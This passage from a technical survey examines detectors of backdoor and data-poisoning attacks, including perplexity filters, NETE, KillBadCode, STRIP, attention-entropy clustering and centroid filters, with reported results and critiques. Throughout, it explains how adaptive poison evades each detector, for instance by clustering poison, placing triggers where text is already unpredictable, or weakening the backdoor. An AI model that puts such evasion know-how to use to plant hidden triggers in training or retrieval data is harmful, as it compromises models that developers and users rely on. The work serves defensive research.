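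Using several trigger words can also defeat the test. *UOR* (2023) reports that ONION was ineffective against its attack and suggests that the perplexity stays high after one trigger word is removed because the others remain. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing one of several surprising words should still lower the perplexity somewhat. But if the words are copies of each other, the later copies are easier for a language model to predict. Deleting the first copy then makes the second one harder to predict, so the score changes little.

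For triggers that consist of syntax or style, there may be no single word to delete. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that ONION missed far more poisoned examples than it caught when the poisoned sentences kept their normal structure. But results vary a great deal. In *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured AUROCs for ONION of 0.71 to 0.95 on syntactic triggers, higher than its 0.54 to 0.72 on inserted rare words. This is probably because software had badly rewritten the sentences to fit an unusual grammatical pattern, and one of their examples is close to nonsense. A competent rewrite would not leave that evidence. On tweets rewritten in a formal style or as song lyrics, ONION scored 0.37 and 0.34, so it tended to rank clean tweets as more suspicious than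 poisoned ones.

The test still catches some poison in the fine-tuning data of recent language models. In *CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026), ONION, at a false positive rate of 5%, flagged between 20% and 72% of the poison from five attacks with fixed triggers. It flagged only 6% of the poison from an attack without one, barely better than the 5% that discarding examples at random would catch.

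### Sliding windows

A local test that takes less computation scores the text once, then calculates perplexity over a short window of neighbouring tokens. The detector moves the window along the text and flags the example if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. In the 500-token passage, a three-token window that includes the trigger has a perplexity of about 58. A seven-token window that includes it has a perplexity of about 13, still well above the whole passage's 4.47.

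Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested this on fine-tuning examples in which an attacker's text sits inside an otherwise harmless answer. They compared text inserted at a random point with text at points where the normal continuation is already hard to predict. They then added linking text, so that the insertion fitted its surroundings. The detector's true positive rates were:

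| Insertion | Window of 3 tokens | Window of 5 | Window of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 87.2% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| Chosen position | 45.6% | 42.8% | 19.6% |
| Chosen position and linking text | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| False positive rate | 13.6% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

The paper describes the first result as 86.8% accuracy at a false positive rate of about 10%, although its table gives a false positive rate of 13.6%. Placement reduced detection more than the linking text did. It cut the true positive rate almost in half, even though the inserted words stayed the same, because a jump in perplexity is less noticeable where perplexity also jumps in clean text.

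The accuracy figure also assumes equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. At the 2% poison rate Liang and colleagues used in their attack experiments, about 12% of the examples the three-token window flags would be poisoned in the easiest case and 4% in the hardest.

Using windows avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long texts, because they contain more windows. Names, numbers, quotations and changes of subject produce short bursts of high perplexity. If each window of clean text had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the windows were independent, the detector would flag about 5% of clean 50-token texts and 39% of clean 500-token texts. A fixed threshold would therefore remove a disproportionate share of long documents.

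Windowed perplexity detects unnatural poison better than whole-text perplexity does. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, compared the two on databases that a language model searches for answers, rather than on training sets. Across four attacks and five databases, windowed perplexity caught 71–85% of the poisoned texts, compared with 41–76% for whole-text perplexity, and usually raised fewer false alarms.

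Their own detector, RAGuard, splits each text into two halves. It flags the text if the difference in perplexity between the halves, or the perplexity of either half, is unusually high compared with 1,000 texts sampled from the database. It caught at least 91% of the poisoned texts, with false positive rates of 2% to 10%. However, RAGuard also removes texts that are suspiciously similar to the user's question, a step that can't be used on training data because there is no question. Halves are also too long for their perplexity to reveal a single-word trigger. The trigger in the 500-token passage would raise the perplexity of its half only from 4.47 to 4.61.

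### Comparing a text with altered copies

Peng and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on finding the trigger's position. Their method, NETE, makes many slightly altered copies of each text by hiding about 10% of the words, in stretches of one or two, and having a second language model fill the gaps. A scoring model such as GPT-2 then computes the log-probability of the original and of each copy. The main quantity is

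d = log p(original) − average log p(copies)

which NETE adjusts for how much the copies' scores vary. It flags texts with a low value.

The reasoning is that the words in normal text usually fit together, so replacing some of them at random makes the text less probable and d is large. A text with an odd trigger or an unfamiliar style is already improbable. Replacing some of its words lowers its probability less, and may remove part of what made it odd. If a normal text had a log-probability of −100 and its altered copies averaged −115, d would be 15. For a poisoned text at −130 with copies averaging −134, d would be 4.

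NETE had the highest AUROC for every type of trigger and dataset in the main experiments. The table gives the range over the datasets, with ONION and the log-probability of the whole text for comparison:

| Trigger | Whole text | ONION | NETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.62–0.77 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.64–0.77 | 0.60–0.77 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Syntax | 0.77–0.95 | 0.71–0.95 | 0.89–0.98 |
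| Style | 0.42–0.90 | 0.34–0.88 | 0.66–0.96 |
| Backdoors for large language models | 0.60–0.94 | 0.49–0.81 | 0.72–0.99 |

The whole-text score did at least as well as ONION in all 21 combinations of dataset and trigger in the first four rows. The texts in these datasets had mean lengths of 28 to 176 words, and the word attack inserted three triggers into each text, so averaging over the whole text hid relatively little. In principle, deleting words has a clearer advantage on long texts with a single trigger, which these experiments did not test.

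NETE's advantage is also smaller when a defender has to choose a threshold than when it is measured by AUROC. Peng and colleagues chose a threshold from 200 examples with known rare-word triggers and applied it to the other kinds of trigger. NETE averaged 0.77 and ONION 0.76, on a measure they don't name. They report no true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

Fluent machine-written poison may be harder for NETE to detect. Mitchell and colleagues introduced DetectGPT in 2023 to recognise machine-written text. It uses almost the same calculation as NETE, but a large d is the warning sign, since language models tend to produce text that any alteration makes less probable. In a dataset of human writing, poison written by a language model could therefore score as cleaner than the clean examples under NETE. NETE did detect text that ChatGPT had rewritten as poetry in a test by Peng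 and colleagues, but poetry stands out among news items and reviews, so the result is weak evidence that NETE would detect machine-written poison in ordinary prose.

### Deleting tokens from source code

Programs are more repetitive than prose, so a very simple language model can learn what normal code looks like. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this in its detector, KillBadCode. The detector trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean code snippets. It then deletes one token at a time from the suspect dataset and records how much each deletion lowers the average loss.

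Up to this point the method resembles ONION, but KillBadCode then adds up the reductions for each distinct token over the entire dataset instead of judging each snippet by its own scores. It treats the 10 tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every snippet that contains one of them. Using totals helps because harmless tokens often look suspicious in a single snippet. In one example, an ordinary token scored higher than the trigger within a snippet but far lower over the whole dataset, where the trigger recurred in places it didn't fit.

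Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five ways of poisoning code on four tasks, such as finding defects and repairing bugs, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. It caught every poisoned example in all 20 combinations. The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.3%, but the 20 figures in the paper average 6.8%. They range from 0.5% to 23.4% and are highest when the trigger is a renamed variable.

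The paper also reports precision mostly above 85%, which fits a test set with about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. At the stated poison rate of 1%, a false positive rate of 6.8% would mean a precision of about 13%. The perfect recall is also hard to reconcile with one attack on bug repair, which still succeeded 15% of the time after filtering, compared with 0% for a model trained on clean code. In the other cases, the success rate fell close to that of a clean model.

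ONION did badly in the same tests. It caught 7% to 49% of the poisoned snippets and flagged 34% to 86% of the clean ones, and in every case it flagged a larger share of the clean code than of the poison. This was partly because Sun and colleagues flagged any token whose removal lowered the perplexity at all, instead of tuning the threshold. But in one snippet they examined, where the trigger was an inserted statement, deleting any one of the statement's tokens raised the perplexity, so no positive threshold would have caught the trigger.

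A stronger language model made KillBadCode worse. On one attack, the 4-gram model gave a false positive rate of 3.8%. Replacing it with CodeLlama, a large model trained on code, kept recall at 100% but raised the false positive rate to 93%. With CodeBERT, the detector also missed 40% of the poisoned examples. According to the researchers, large models use the wider context to interpret an odd token, whereas the 4-gram model uses only a few neighbouring tokens and was not trained on the trigger.

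The method also depends on how the tokenizer splits code. When Sun and colleagues switched to CodeBERT's coarser tokenizer, recall on defect detection fell from 100% to 8%, apparently because the triggers were merged into longer tokens.

Two adaptive attacks that chose more natural-looking triggers lowered average recall only to 96% and 95%. Both judged naturalness with CodeBERT rather than the detector's 4-gram model, so an attack that used the 4-gram model might lower recall further. Very common tokens would evade detection, but they made poor triggers in a code-search experiment because they also appear in many clean examples.

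Adding up each token's scores over a dataset works only if the same tokens recur in the poisoned examples, and a trigger that is a topic or a writing style may not have any such tokens. The trigger must also recur often enough to stand out. KillBadCode kept its perfect recall at poison rates from 1% to 50%, but in a pretraining corpus with 250 poisoned documents among millions, common tokens with small individual scores could easily accumulate higher totals than the trigger.

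### The cost of scoring every word

A whole-text score needs one pass of the language model over each text. A sliding window needs no more, because it reuses the token probabilities from that pass. ONION needs another pass for every word:

| Method | Passes of the scoring model for a 500-word text |
|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 1 |
| Sliding window | 1 |
| NETE with 50 copies | 51, plus 50 rounds of filling gaps |
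| ONION | 501 |

ONION runs a pass for each word, and each pass covers nearly the whole text, so the computation grows with the square of the length. A 20-word sentence needs only 21 short passes, including one for the full sentence, so the original experiments took little computation. Reusing the calculations for the words before each deletion would save about half the work on long texts.

This is practical with a small model for a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, but not for pretraining data. The smallest GPT-2 has 117 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the 13 billion in Souly and colleagues' largest model. But running ONION with it on 500-word documents would still take about as much computation as training the 13-billion-parameter model on them, by the usual rule that training takes three times as much computation as a single scoring pass.

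NETE's computing time per text doesn't depend on the number of words in the same way, since its AUROC stops improving at around 50 copies. Peng and colleagues report that it took about two minutes to process 10,000 short news items and under eight minutes for 10,000 longer reviews, but they don't say how many copies they made. They say the method may be slow on large datasets.

KillBadCode scores as many deletions as ONION, but its 4-gram model needs far less computation. Deleting a token changes the probabilities of only the next three tokens, and the model finds each probability by looking up counts. KillBadCode took 5 to 43 minutes per dataset, including training, while ONION with a 7-billion-parameter model took 17 to 43 hours.

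## Entropy of predictions and of attention

Entropy-based detectors usually measure how a model that has already learned the backdoor reacts to each example. They depend on the trigger having a strong, consistent effect, which several kinds of trigger lack.

### Calculating prediction entropy

For a classifier that gives the probabilities p₁ to pₖ to k possible classes, the Shannon entropy of the prediction, in bits, is

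H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

where a class with zero probability contributes nothing. Suppose a model gives four classes the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes 0.043 bits and the others 0.066 each, so the entropy is 0.24 bits. With the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, and the entropy is 1.85 bits. The maximum for four classes is 2 bits, when all are equally likely. For ten classes it is 3.32 bits, and for two it is 1 bit.

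To distinguish poisoned training examples from clean ones, a defender can disturb each example and check whether the entropy of the model's prediction stays low. The entropy on the unaltered example is of little use, because a well-trained classifier's predictions have low entropy for most of its training data, clean or poisoned.

### Blending images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind. The defender makes many copies of a suspect image, blends each with a different clean image, and has the model classify the results. Blending obscures much of an ordinary image, so the model's predictions become less certain or change. If the image contains a trigger that survives blending, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class with near certainty. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 received various labels when blended with other digits. When a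 small square was added to the corner as a trigger, the blended copies of the same 8 were all labelled 7.

The score is the average entropy over the N blended copies:

score = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

A low score is suspicious. STRIP calculates the entropy of each prediction and then averages the entropies. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to the digit 3 for one blended copy and to the digit 5 for another, both entropies are zero and so is the score, even though the predictions disagree completely. Averaging the two predictions first would give each digit a probability of 0.5, and the entropy would be 1 bit. The score therefore measures the uncertainty of the individual predictions, whereas the paper's explanation emphasises changes in the predicted class from one blended copy to the next. High uncertainty and changes in the predicted class usually occur together, but not always.

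Gao and colleagues set the threshold using clean images alone. They assume that their scores follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and choose the score below which a given share of clean images should fall. For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation 0.30, so a false positive rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.28. The assumption is less reliable in the extreme tail. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a false positive rate of 0.05% would have required a negative threshold, and entropy can't be negative.

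### Screening inputs to a finished model

STRIP was designed for someone who receives a finished model and wants to check each input as it arrives. Gao and colleagues even assumed that the defender would never see the poisoned training data. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the set of German traffic signs, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per test and 100 blended copies of each. At a false positive rate of 1%, which they call the false rejection rate, the results were:

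| Dataset and trigger | Mean score of clean images (bits) | Threshold (bits) | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the false acceptance rate, or share of triggered images missed, was below 1% on average, but the square trigger on MNIST required a false positive rate of 3% to get there. The paper states that 1% was always enough. MNIST also had by far the lowest clean scores. The model was probably confident about many blended digits even when its predictions varied. Averaging the separate entropies would then give clean images low scores, close to those of triggered images.

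Several variations made little difference to STRIP's performance. It still worked with ten triggers, whether each led to a different class or all led to the same one. With a trigger that was 90% transparent, it missed 0.1% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It did slightly worse on a shallow CIFAR-10 network with only 70% accuracy than on the deeper one, missing 0.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

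When STRIP missed a triggered image, the trigger had usually failed to change the model's prediction. Such a miss is harmless when a defender is screening inputs, but it could matter in a training set, where an example can help teach the backdoor even if the trained model doesn't respond to it reliably.

### Filtering a training set

To use STRIP on training data, the defender must first train a model on the suspect dataset, so that the model learns any backdoor, and then blend and score every training image. The method requires a small set of trusted images for blending and for setting the threshold.

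This is practical for a small image dataset. With 100 copies of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the model makes 5 million predictions. As a rule, training on an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, so these predictions are equivalent to about 33 passes of training. Gao and colleagues used 125 passes to train their CIFAR-10 model. Ten copies were enough in their traffic-sign test, which would reduce the computation to about three passes. As with recording losses, the extra computation is much harder to justify for a model that sees each example only once.

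Qi and colleagues applied STRIP to poisoned training sets in their comparison of detectors. They chose as low a poison rate as they could for each attack while keeping it effective, and ran every experiment three times. STRIP flagged about 10% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the traffic signs. Its average true positive rates, and the attack success rates of CIFAR-10 models before and after filtering, were:

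| Attack and trigger | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, traffic signs | Attack success before and after filtering, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: patch | 100% | 99.7% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Trojan: patch | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% → 2.4% |
| CL: clean-label | 100% | not tested | 99.8% → 1.4% |
| SIG: clean-label, faint stripes over the whole image | 97.5% | 51.6% | 80.2% → 10.1% |
| Blend: faint picture over the whole image | 14.0% | 58.4% | 93.5% → 88.5% |
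| Dynamic: different for each image | 99.8% | 96.9% | 99.3% → 4.9% |
| ISSBA: different for each image, nearly invisible | 67.4% | not tested | 100% → 33.8% |
| WaNet: slight warping of the image | 4.3% | 9.5% | 93.9% → 81.8% |
| TaCT: works only on some classes | 50.7% | 35.9% | 99.6% → 97.3% |
| Adap-Patch: adaptive attack | 0.5% | 3.0% | 100% → 98.3% |
| Adap-Blend: adaptive attack | 0.9% | 2.6% | 84.8% → 80.3% |

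Discarding images at random would catch about 10% of the poison at this false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, STRIP did worse than that against WaNet and both adaptive attacks, so it tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. A likely reason is that each poisoned image combined its original content with a trigger for another class, which gave the model conflicting evidence. When blending weakened both, the model may have been less certain than it was about a blended clean image.

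Removing only part of the poison often did little to lower the attack success rate. With half of the TaCT images removed from CIFAR-10, the rate was still 97.3%. On the traffic signs, removing 58% of the Blend images lowered it only from 98.2% to 89.9%. Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues developed, detected at least 94% of the poison in every case compared.

Losing clean images to STRIP was a smaller problem. Filtering unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 92.8%. But at a poison rate of 0.3%, only about 3% of the flagged images would be poisoned, even if STRIP caught every poisoned one.

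### Triggers that fade under blending

STRIP assumes that the trigger determines the prediction in nearly every blended copy. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the trigger survives in a share s of the copies, where the entropy is close to zero, and the other copies behave like blends of a clean image. The score is then

(1 − s) × the average score of a clean image

In Gao and colleagues' tests with the small CIFAR-10 trigger, clean images averaged 0.97 bits of entropy and the threshold was 0.28, so the trigger would have to survive in more than 71% of the copies for STRIP to flag an image. On the traffic signs, it would have to survive in more than 85%. Allowing a false positive rate of 10% would raise the CIFAR-10 threshold to about 0.59 bits, but the trigger would still have to survive in about 40% of the copies.

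STRIP can detect some triggers that cover the whole image, although these are often described as its blind spot. On CIFAR-10, it had a low detection rate for Blend but caught nearly all the poison with faint stripes. Gao and colleagues also tested a cartoon picture spread over the entire image at 70% transparency, and their model gave every triggered image a lower score than every clean one. But the highest score of a triggered image was 0.0024 bits and the lowest score of a clean image was 0.0035, a gap so small that a slightly weaker backdoor could have closed it.

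Detection depends on whether enough of the trigger remains after blending for the model to recognise it. A high-contrast patch usually stays visible in the blended image. A faint pattern loses contrast, and details from the second image can hide it. The warping in WaNet is especially fragile because it consists of small shifts in the shapes of the original image, and the second image has no such shifts.

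This also helps to explain the mixed results for triggers that vary by image. A trigger that works only with one particular image may fail once blending changes that image. STRIP still found almost all the Dynamic poison, which also uses a different trigger for each image, presumably because its patterns remained recognisable after blending. For ISSBA, the detection rate averaged 67% over three runs, but the standard deviation was 46 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to what a defender should expect from a single run.

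### Triggers that work only on some inputs

A second assumption is that the trigger works whatever else the image contains. Some backdoors respond only when the trigger appears on images of certain classes, such as one kind of traffic sign. Blending adds evidence of other classes, which may stop the backdoor from activating.

Gao and colleagues tested such a backdoor on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 98% of images from the seven classes the attacker had chosen, but on 20% and 12% of images from two other classes. The scores of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, and they suggested that a defender with known triggered images could use the difference. They concluded that STRIP was not effective against this attack if the defender had no such images.

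Someone filtering a training set has the poisoned images but doesn't know which ones they are. In this setting, in the comparison by Qi and colleagues, STRIP found 51% of TaCT's poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 36% on the traffic signs. Both are well above the 10% expected from random removal, so the signal is real, but it was too weak to stop the attack.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar restriction in classifiers that label Android apps as malicious or harmless. It compares an ordinary backdoor, which makes any malware with the trigger pass as harmless, with backdoors meant to protect only one family of malware. It tests STRIP on inputs to the trained classifier, not on the training data. It combines each app's list of features with those of 100 randomly chosen clean apps, instead of blending pictures.

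STRIP had an AUROC of 0.801 on the ordinary backdoor. On three backdoors that each protected a different family, its AUROC was 0.486, 0.396 and 0.472, which is no better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 15%, it caught 66% of the inputs with the ordinary trigger and 10–12% of those with the selective triggers.

Even against the ordinary backdoor, STRIP is less useful than its AUROC suggests. At a false positive rate of 3%, it caught only 3% of the triggered inputs, no better than random flagging. Yang and colleagues suggest that adding together two apps' mostly zero features can easily produce a combination unlike any real app, which makes the classifier unsure even when the trigger is present. STRIP may therefore be a poor match for this type of data.

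The test may also exaggerate how well the selective backdoors evade detection. Each test used 2,000 triggered apps, including harmless ones, but the three protected families had only 48, 210 and 142 apps. Unless the researchers reused apps, most of the triggered inputs came from outside the protected family, where the backdoor was not designed to change the classification. STRIP had much less to detect in those inputs, so the AUROCs don't show how often it would miss an app that the backdoor protects.

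### Weak backdoors

STRIP also depends on the strength of the backdoor. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) studied image classifiers from a malicious supplier who had deliberately weakened the link between trigger and target class, so the trigger changed the prediction only occasionally. The models kept their normal accuracy on clean images but were measurably biased towards the attacker's class when the trigger was present.

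The entropies of clean and triggered images were clearly separate when the backdoor was strong but overlapped when it was weak, and STRIP classified the models with weak backdoors as clean for both types of trigger tested. When Riaz and Yu altered the triggered images by increasing amounts, the strong backdoors kept working but the weak ones quickly stopped, which removed the stable predictions that STRIP relies on. Riaz and Yu show the overlap in plots but give no detection rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

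Their experiments concern finished models and the inputs to them. The supplier controls the whole training process and so has more power than someone who can only add examples to a dataset. But a poisoned dataset can also produce a weak backdoor, such as when the poison rate is low or the trigger is hard to learn. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, the attack with faint stripes succeeded 80% of the time on CIFAR-10, where STRIP found 97.5% of the poison. On the traffic signs, it succeeded 53% of the time and STRIP found 52%. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

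A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee detection. WaNet succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet STRIP missed 96% of its poisoned examples. The attack success rate measures the trigger's effect on unblended images, but STRIP works only if the trigger has the same effect after the image is blended with others.

### Images with many predictions

A segmentation model, which a driverless car might use to find roads and pedestrians, predicts a class for every pixel, whereas an image classifier makes one prediction for the whole image. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied STRIP to segmentation models in *Poisoning the Pixels* by calculating the entropy at each pixel and combining the values into one score for the image.

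They tested STRIP against nine backdoor attacks. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, and it never detected more than 11% of the poisoned images. In each test, a backdoored model scored clean and poisoned images. The researchers say only that these images were randomly sampled from the dataset, so the results could apply to training images or to new inputs. They report using 250 clean and 250 poisoned images, but for one attack they also report an accuracy of 64% with a true positive rate below 4%. At that rate, accuracy on a balanced sample could not exceed 52%, so at least some of the samples must have been unbalanced. The imbalance affects the accuracy figures much more than the AUROCs.

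Combining the pixels' entropies into one score probably hides much of the signal, just as a long text hides one strange word from a perplexity filter. Suppose a trigger makes the model misclassify a car that covers 5% of the picture. If entropy had been spread evenly across the picture and fell to zero on the car, the average would fall by only about 5%. Ordinary street scenes could easily differ from each other by more than that. Scoring each region separately might work better, but it would give every image more chances to raise a false alarm.

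### An attack on the entropy score

Gao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that made the model's predictions random on blended images containing the trigger. This removed the difference in entropy between clean and triggered images, and the backdoor still worked on 99.95% of unblended images with the trigger.

It also raised the scores of clean images above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, whereas clean images in the ordinary test with the same trigger averaged 1.11 bits. The distribution of these higher scores no longer looked normal. A defender who checked the scores of trusted images would see that something was wrong with the model.

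That is enough for someone deciding whether to use a finished model, since they can reject it. It helps much less with cleaning a dataset, because it doesn't identify the poisoned examples. The defender could discard the dataset or look for them with another statistic.

### Text and speech

The same test works on other kinds of data if the defender can disturb an input without always destroying the trigger. Gao and colleagues suggested replacing randomly chosen words in text, and developed the idea in a follow-up, STRIP-ViTA, which covers vision, text and audio. For audio, it mixes a speech recording with other recordings, much as the original method blends images. At a false positive rate of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed an average of 1.1% of triggered texts and 3.55% of triggered recordings. These tests again screened inputs to trained classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would clean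 a training set.

Replacing words can break the trigger, especially if it is long. If the defender replaces half the words at random, a one-word trigger survives in half the copies, while a trigger that needs five particular words survives in only about 3%. By the same rough calculation as for images, the average entropy would fall by half for the one-word trigger and hardly at all for the five-word trigger. Replacing fewer words preserves more triggers, but it also makes clean texts easier to classify, which lowers their entropy too.

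A topic used as a trigger might survive word replacement better than a fixed phrase, because many words in a text indicate its topic. If a model has learned to label every text about AI as negative, it may continue to do so after the defender replaces half the words. But a clean text with a strong opinion can also keep its label, since several of its words may express the same sentiment. With only two classes, the entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so it would be harder to set a threshold that separates such clean texts from poisoned ones.

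Language models that write free text are harder to test in this way. A classifier has a short list of possible answers, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. The entropy of its next token may be high because several synonyms fit, or low because the grammar allows only one word. A defender would have to group answers by meaning, or restrict the test to tasks with a fixed set of answers.

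### Attention in vision-language models

Using attention can avoid this problem, because attention can be measured whatever answer the model writes. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, divides each picture into a grid of patches. Each layer has its own attention weights for these patches. If these weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the entropy formula applies to them as it does to probabilities.

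Perfectly even attention over a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches has an entropy of 9.17 bits. If one patch receives 90% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.39 bits. A small trigger that draws most of the attention could therefore produce unusually low entropy.

Rong and colleagues used this in Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a filter they introduced in 2025 and intended for companies that fine-tune a model on data uploaded by customers. In their experiments, triggers drew the fine-tuned model's attention to parts of the image unrelated to the question, an effect they call attention collapse.

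BYE first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then records its attention on each training example and calculates the entropy of that attention in each layer. The trigger may affect attention strongly in some layers and hardly at all in others, so BYE looks for layers in which the entropies form two clearly separate groups. For example, two groups centred on 3 and 7 bits, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, would barely overlap. If they were centred on 6.5 and 7 bits with the same spread, most of the values would overlap and the layer would be of little help. BYE then clusters the examples by their entropies in the selected layers, removes the suspicious cluster and fine-tunes the model again.

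Rong and colleagues report that this reduced attack success rates to nearly zero across several datasets, models and types of trigger, while performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Unlike STRIP, which needs clean images for blending, BYE needs no trusted examples. After fine-tuning, it also runs the model only once on each example, instead of once on every blended copy. The defender still has to fine-tune the model twice.

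The method relies on the poisoned examples forming a visible group. A handful among thousands may be too few for a clustering algorithm to separate from ordinary outliers. Attention is also less likely to concentrate on a single spot when the trigger is in the wording of the question or spread evenly over the picture. Clean examples can have low attention entropy too. To read the number on a player's shirt, a model should concentrate on a few patches, so a filter could wrongly flag questions about small details as poison.

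A filter that clusters examples into two groups will do so even if the dataset has no poison. If the entropies form a single symmetrical hump, the filter may split them near the middle, and removing the lower group would then discard about half of the dataset. Requiring a minimum separation between the groups before removing anything reduces this risk. However, a clean dataset that mixes two tasks, such as describing whole scenes and reading small text, could form two groups far enough apart that the filter would still remove one.

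## Distances and clusters within a class

With STRIP, the defender disturbs each example and checks how the model's prediction changes. With embeddings, the defender can instead leave each example as it is and compare it with others that have the same label. This helps when all the poison has the attacker's target label, because the poison is then much more concentrated in that class than in the whole dataset. If 250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, they make up 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of the target class.

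### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filters of this kind average the examples in each class to find its centre, or centroid, and remove the examples that lie far from it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two of them for datasets with two classes. The sphere filter keeps an example x if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

where μ is the centroid of its class and r is the threshold. The slab filter considers only the example's position along the line between the two centroids. It keeps the example if

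|(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s

where μ′ is the centroid of the other class and s is another threshold.

Distance from the centroid becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose clean examples vary around their centroid with a variance of 1 in every dimension, and poisoned examples are shifted by 10 in one of them. With 100 dimensions, a clean example typically lies about 10 from the centroid and a poisoned one about 14. Since the clean distances have a standard deviation of only 0.7, a threshold separates the two groups almost perfectly. With 10,000 dimensions, the same shift gives typical distances of 100 and 100.5, and the AUROC falls to about 0.69, because variation in the other 9,999 dimensions contributes far more to the distance than the shift does.

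Steinhardt and colleagues studied poison meant to raise a model's error rate on all inputs rather than plant a backdoor. They first gave the filters the true centroids, which a real defender wouldn't know. On handwritten 1s and 7s, and on pictures of dogs and fish, the error rate stayed at or below 4% even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. On IMDB film reviews, three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The filter represented each review by its words, drawn from a vocabulary of 89,527. Most of these words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which leaves a lot of room for harmful examples within the thresholds.

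The filters did much worse when they estimated the centroids from the poisoned data. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The poison had moved the centroids, which also changed the direction of the slab. With five or fewer per 100, both datasets remained safe.

### Poison that stays together

The same researchers then tested a wider range of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and let each filter remove the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poison passed all five filters, for different reasons:

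| Filter | What makes an example suspicious | Why the poison passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Large distance from the class centroid | It stayed within the threshold |
| Slab | Large distance along the line between centroids | It stayed within the threshold |
| Nearest neighbours | Large distance to the fifth-closest example | Its closest neighbours were also poisoned |
| Singular vectors | A large component outside the main directions of variation in the data | Many similar examples can create a main direction of their own |
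| Loss | High loss under a model trained on all the data | A model can fit a whole group of similar examples at once |

Placing poisoned examples close together defeats the last three filters but not the two centroid filters, because a small share of poison can't move a centroid far. The poison passed the centroid filters because it could stay within their limits and still do harm.

Even with whichever filter worked best, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a set of spam and ordinary emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Images were less vulnerable, with the error rate rising from 1% to 8% on the dogs and fish and hardly changing on the 1s and 7s. The nearest-neighbour and singular-vector filters added no protection beyond what the other three provided.

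These results are for an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. When the defender's training differed slightly from what the attacker expected, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters still failed. The filters stopped older attacks that were not designed to evade them. The classifiers were also linear and mostly took pixels or word counts as input, so the experiments provide little evidence about neural network embeddings.

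Poisoned examples in a backdoor attack have something in common, so they can form a tight group. Such a group can pass a filter that looks for isolated examples, but clustering algorithms are designed to find it.

### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector based on the idea that a backdoored model assigns clean and poisoned examples to the same class for different reasons. For example, the model identifies an ordinary speed-limit sign by its features, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it recognises a stop sign with the trigger on it. The clean and poisoned examples should therefore have different embeddings.

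In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the values in its last hidden layer for every training example. For each class separately, the defender compresses these values to 10 numbers per example and runs k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, each around its own centre. The defender chooses two groups, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones.

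K-means also splits clean classes, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

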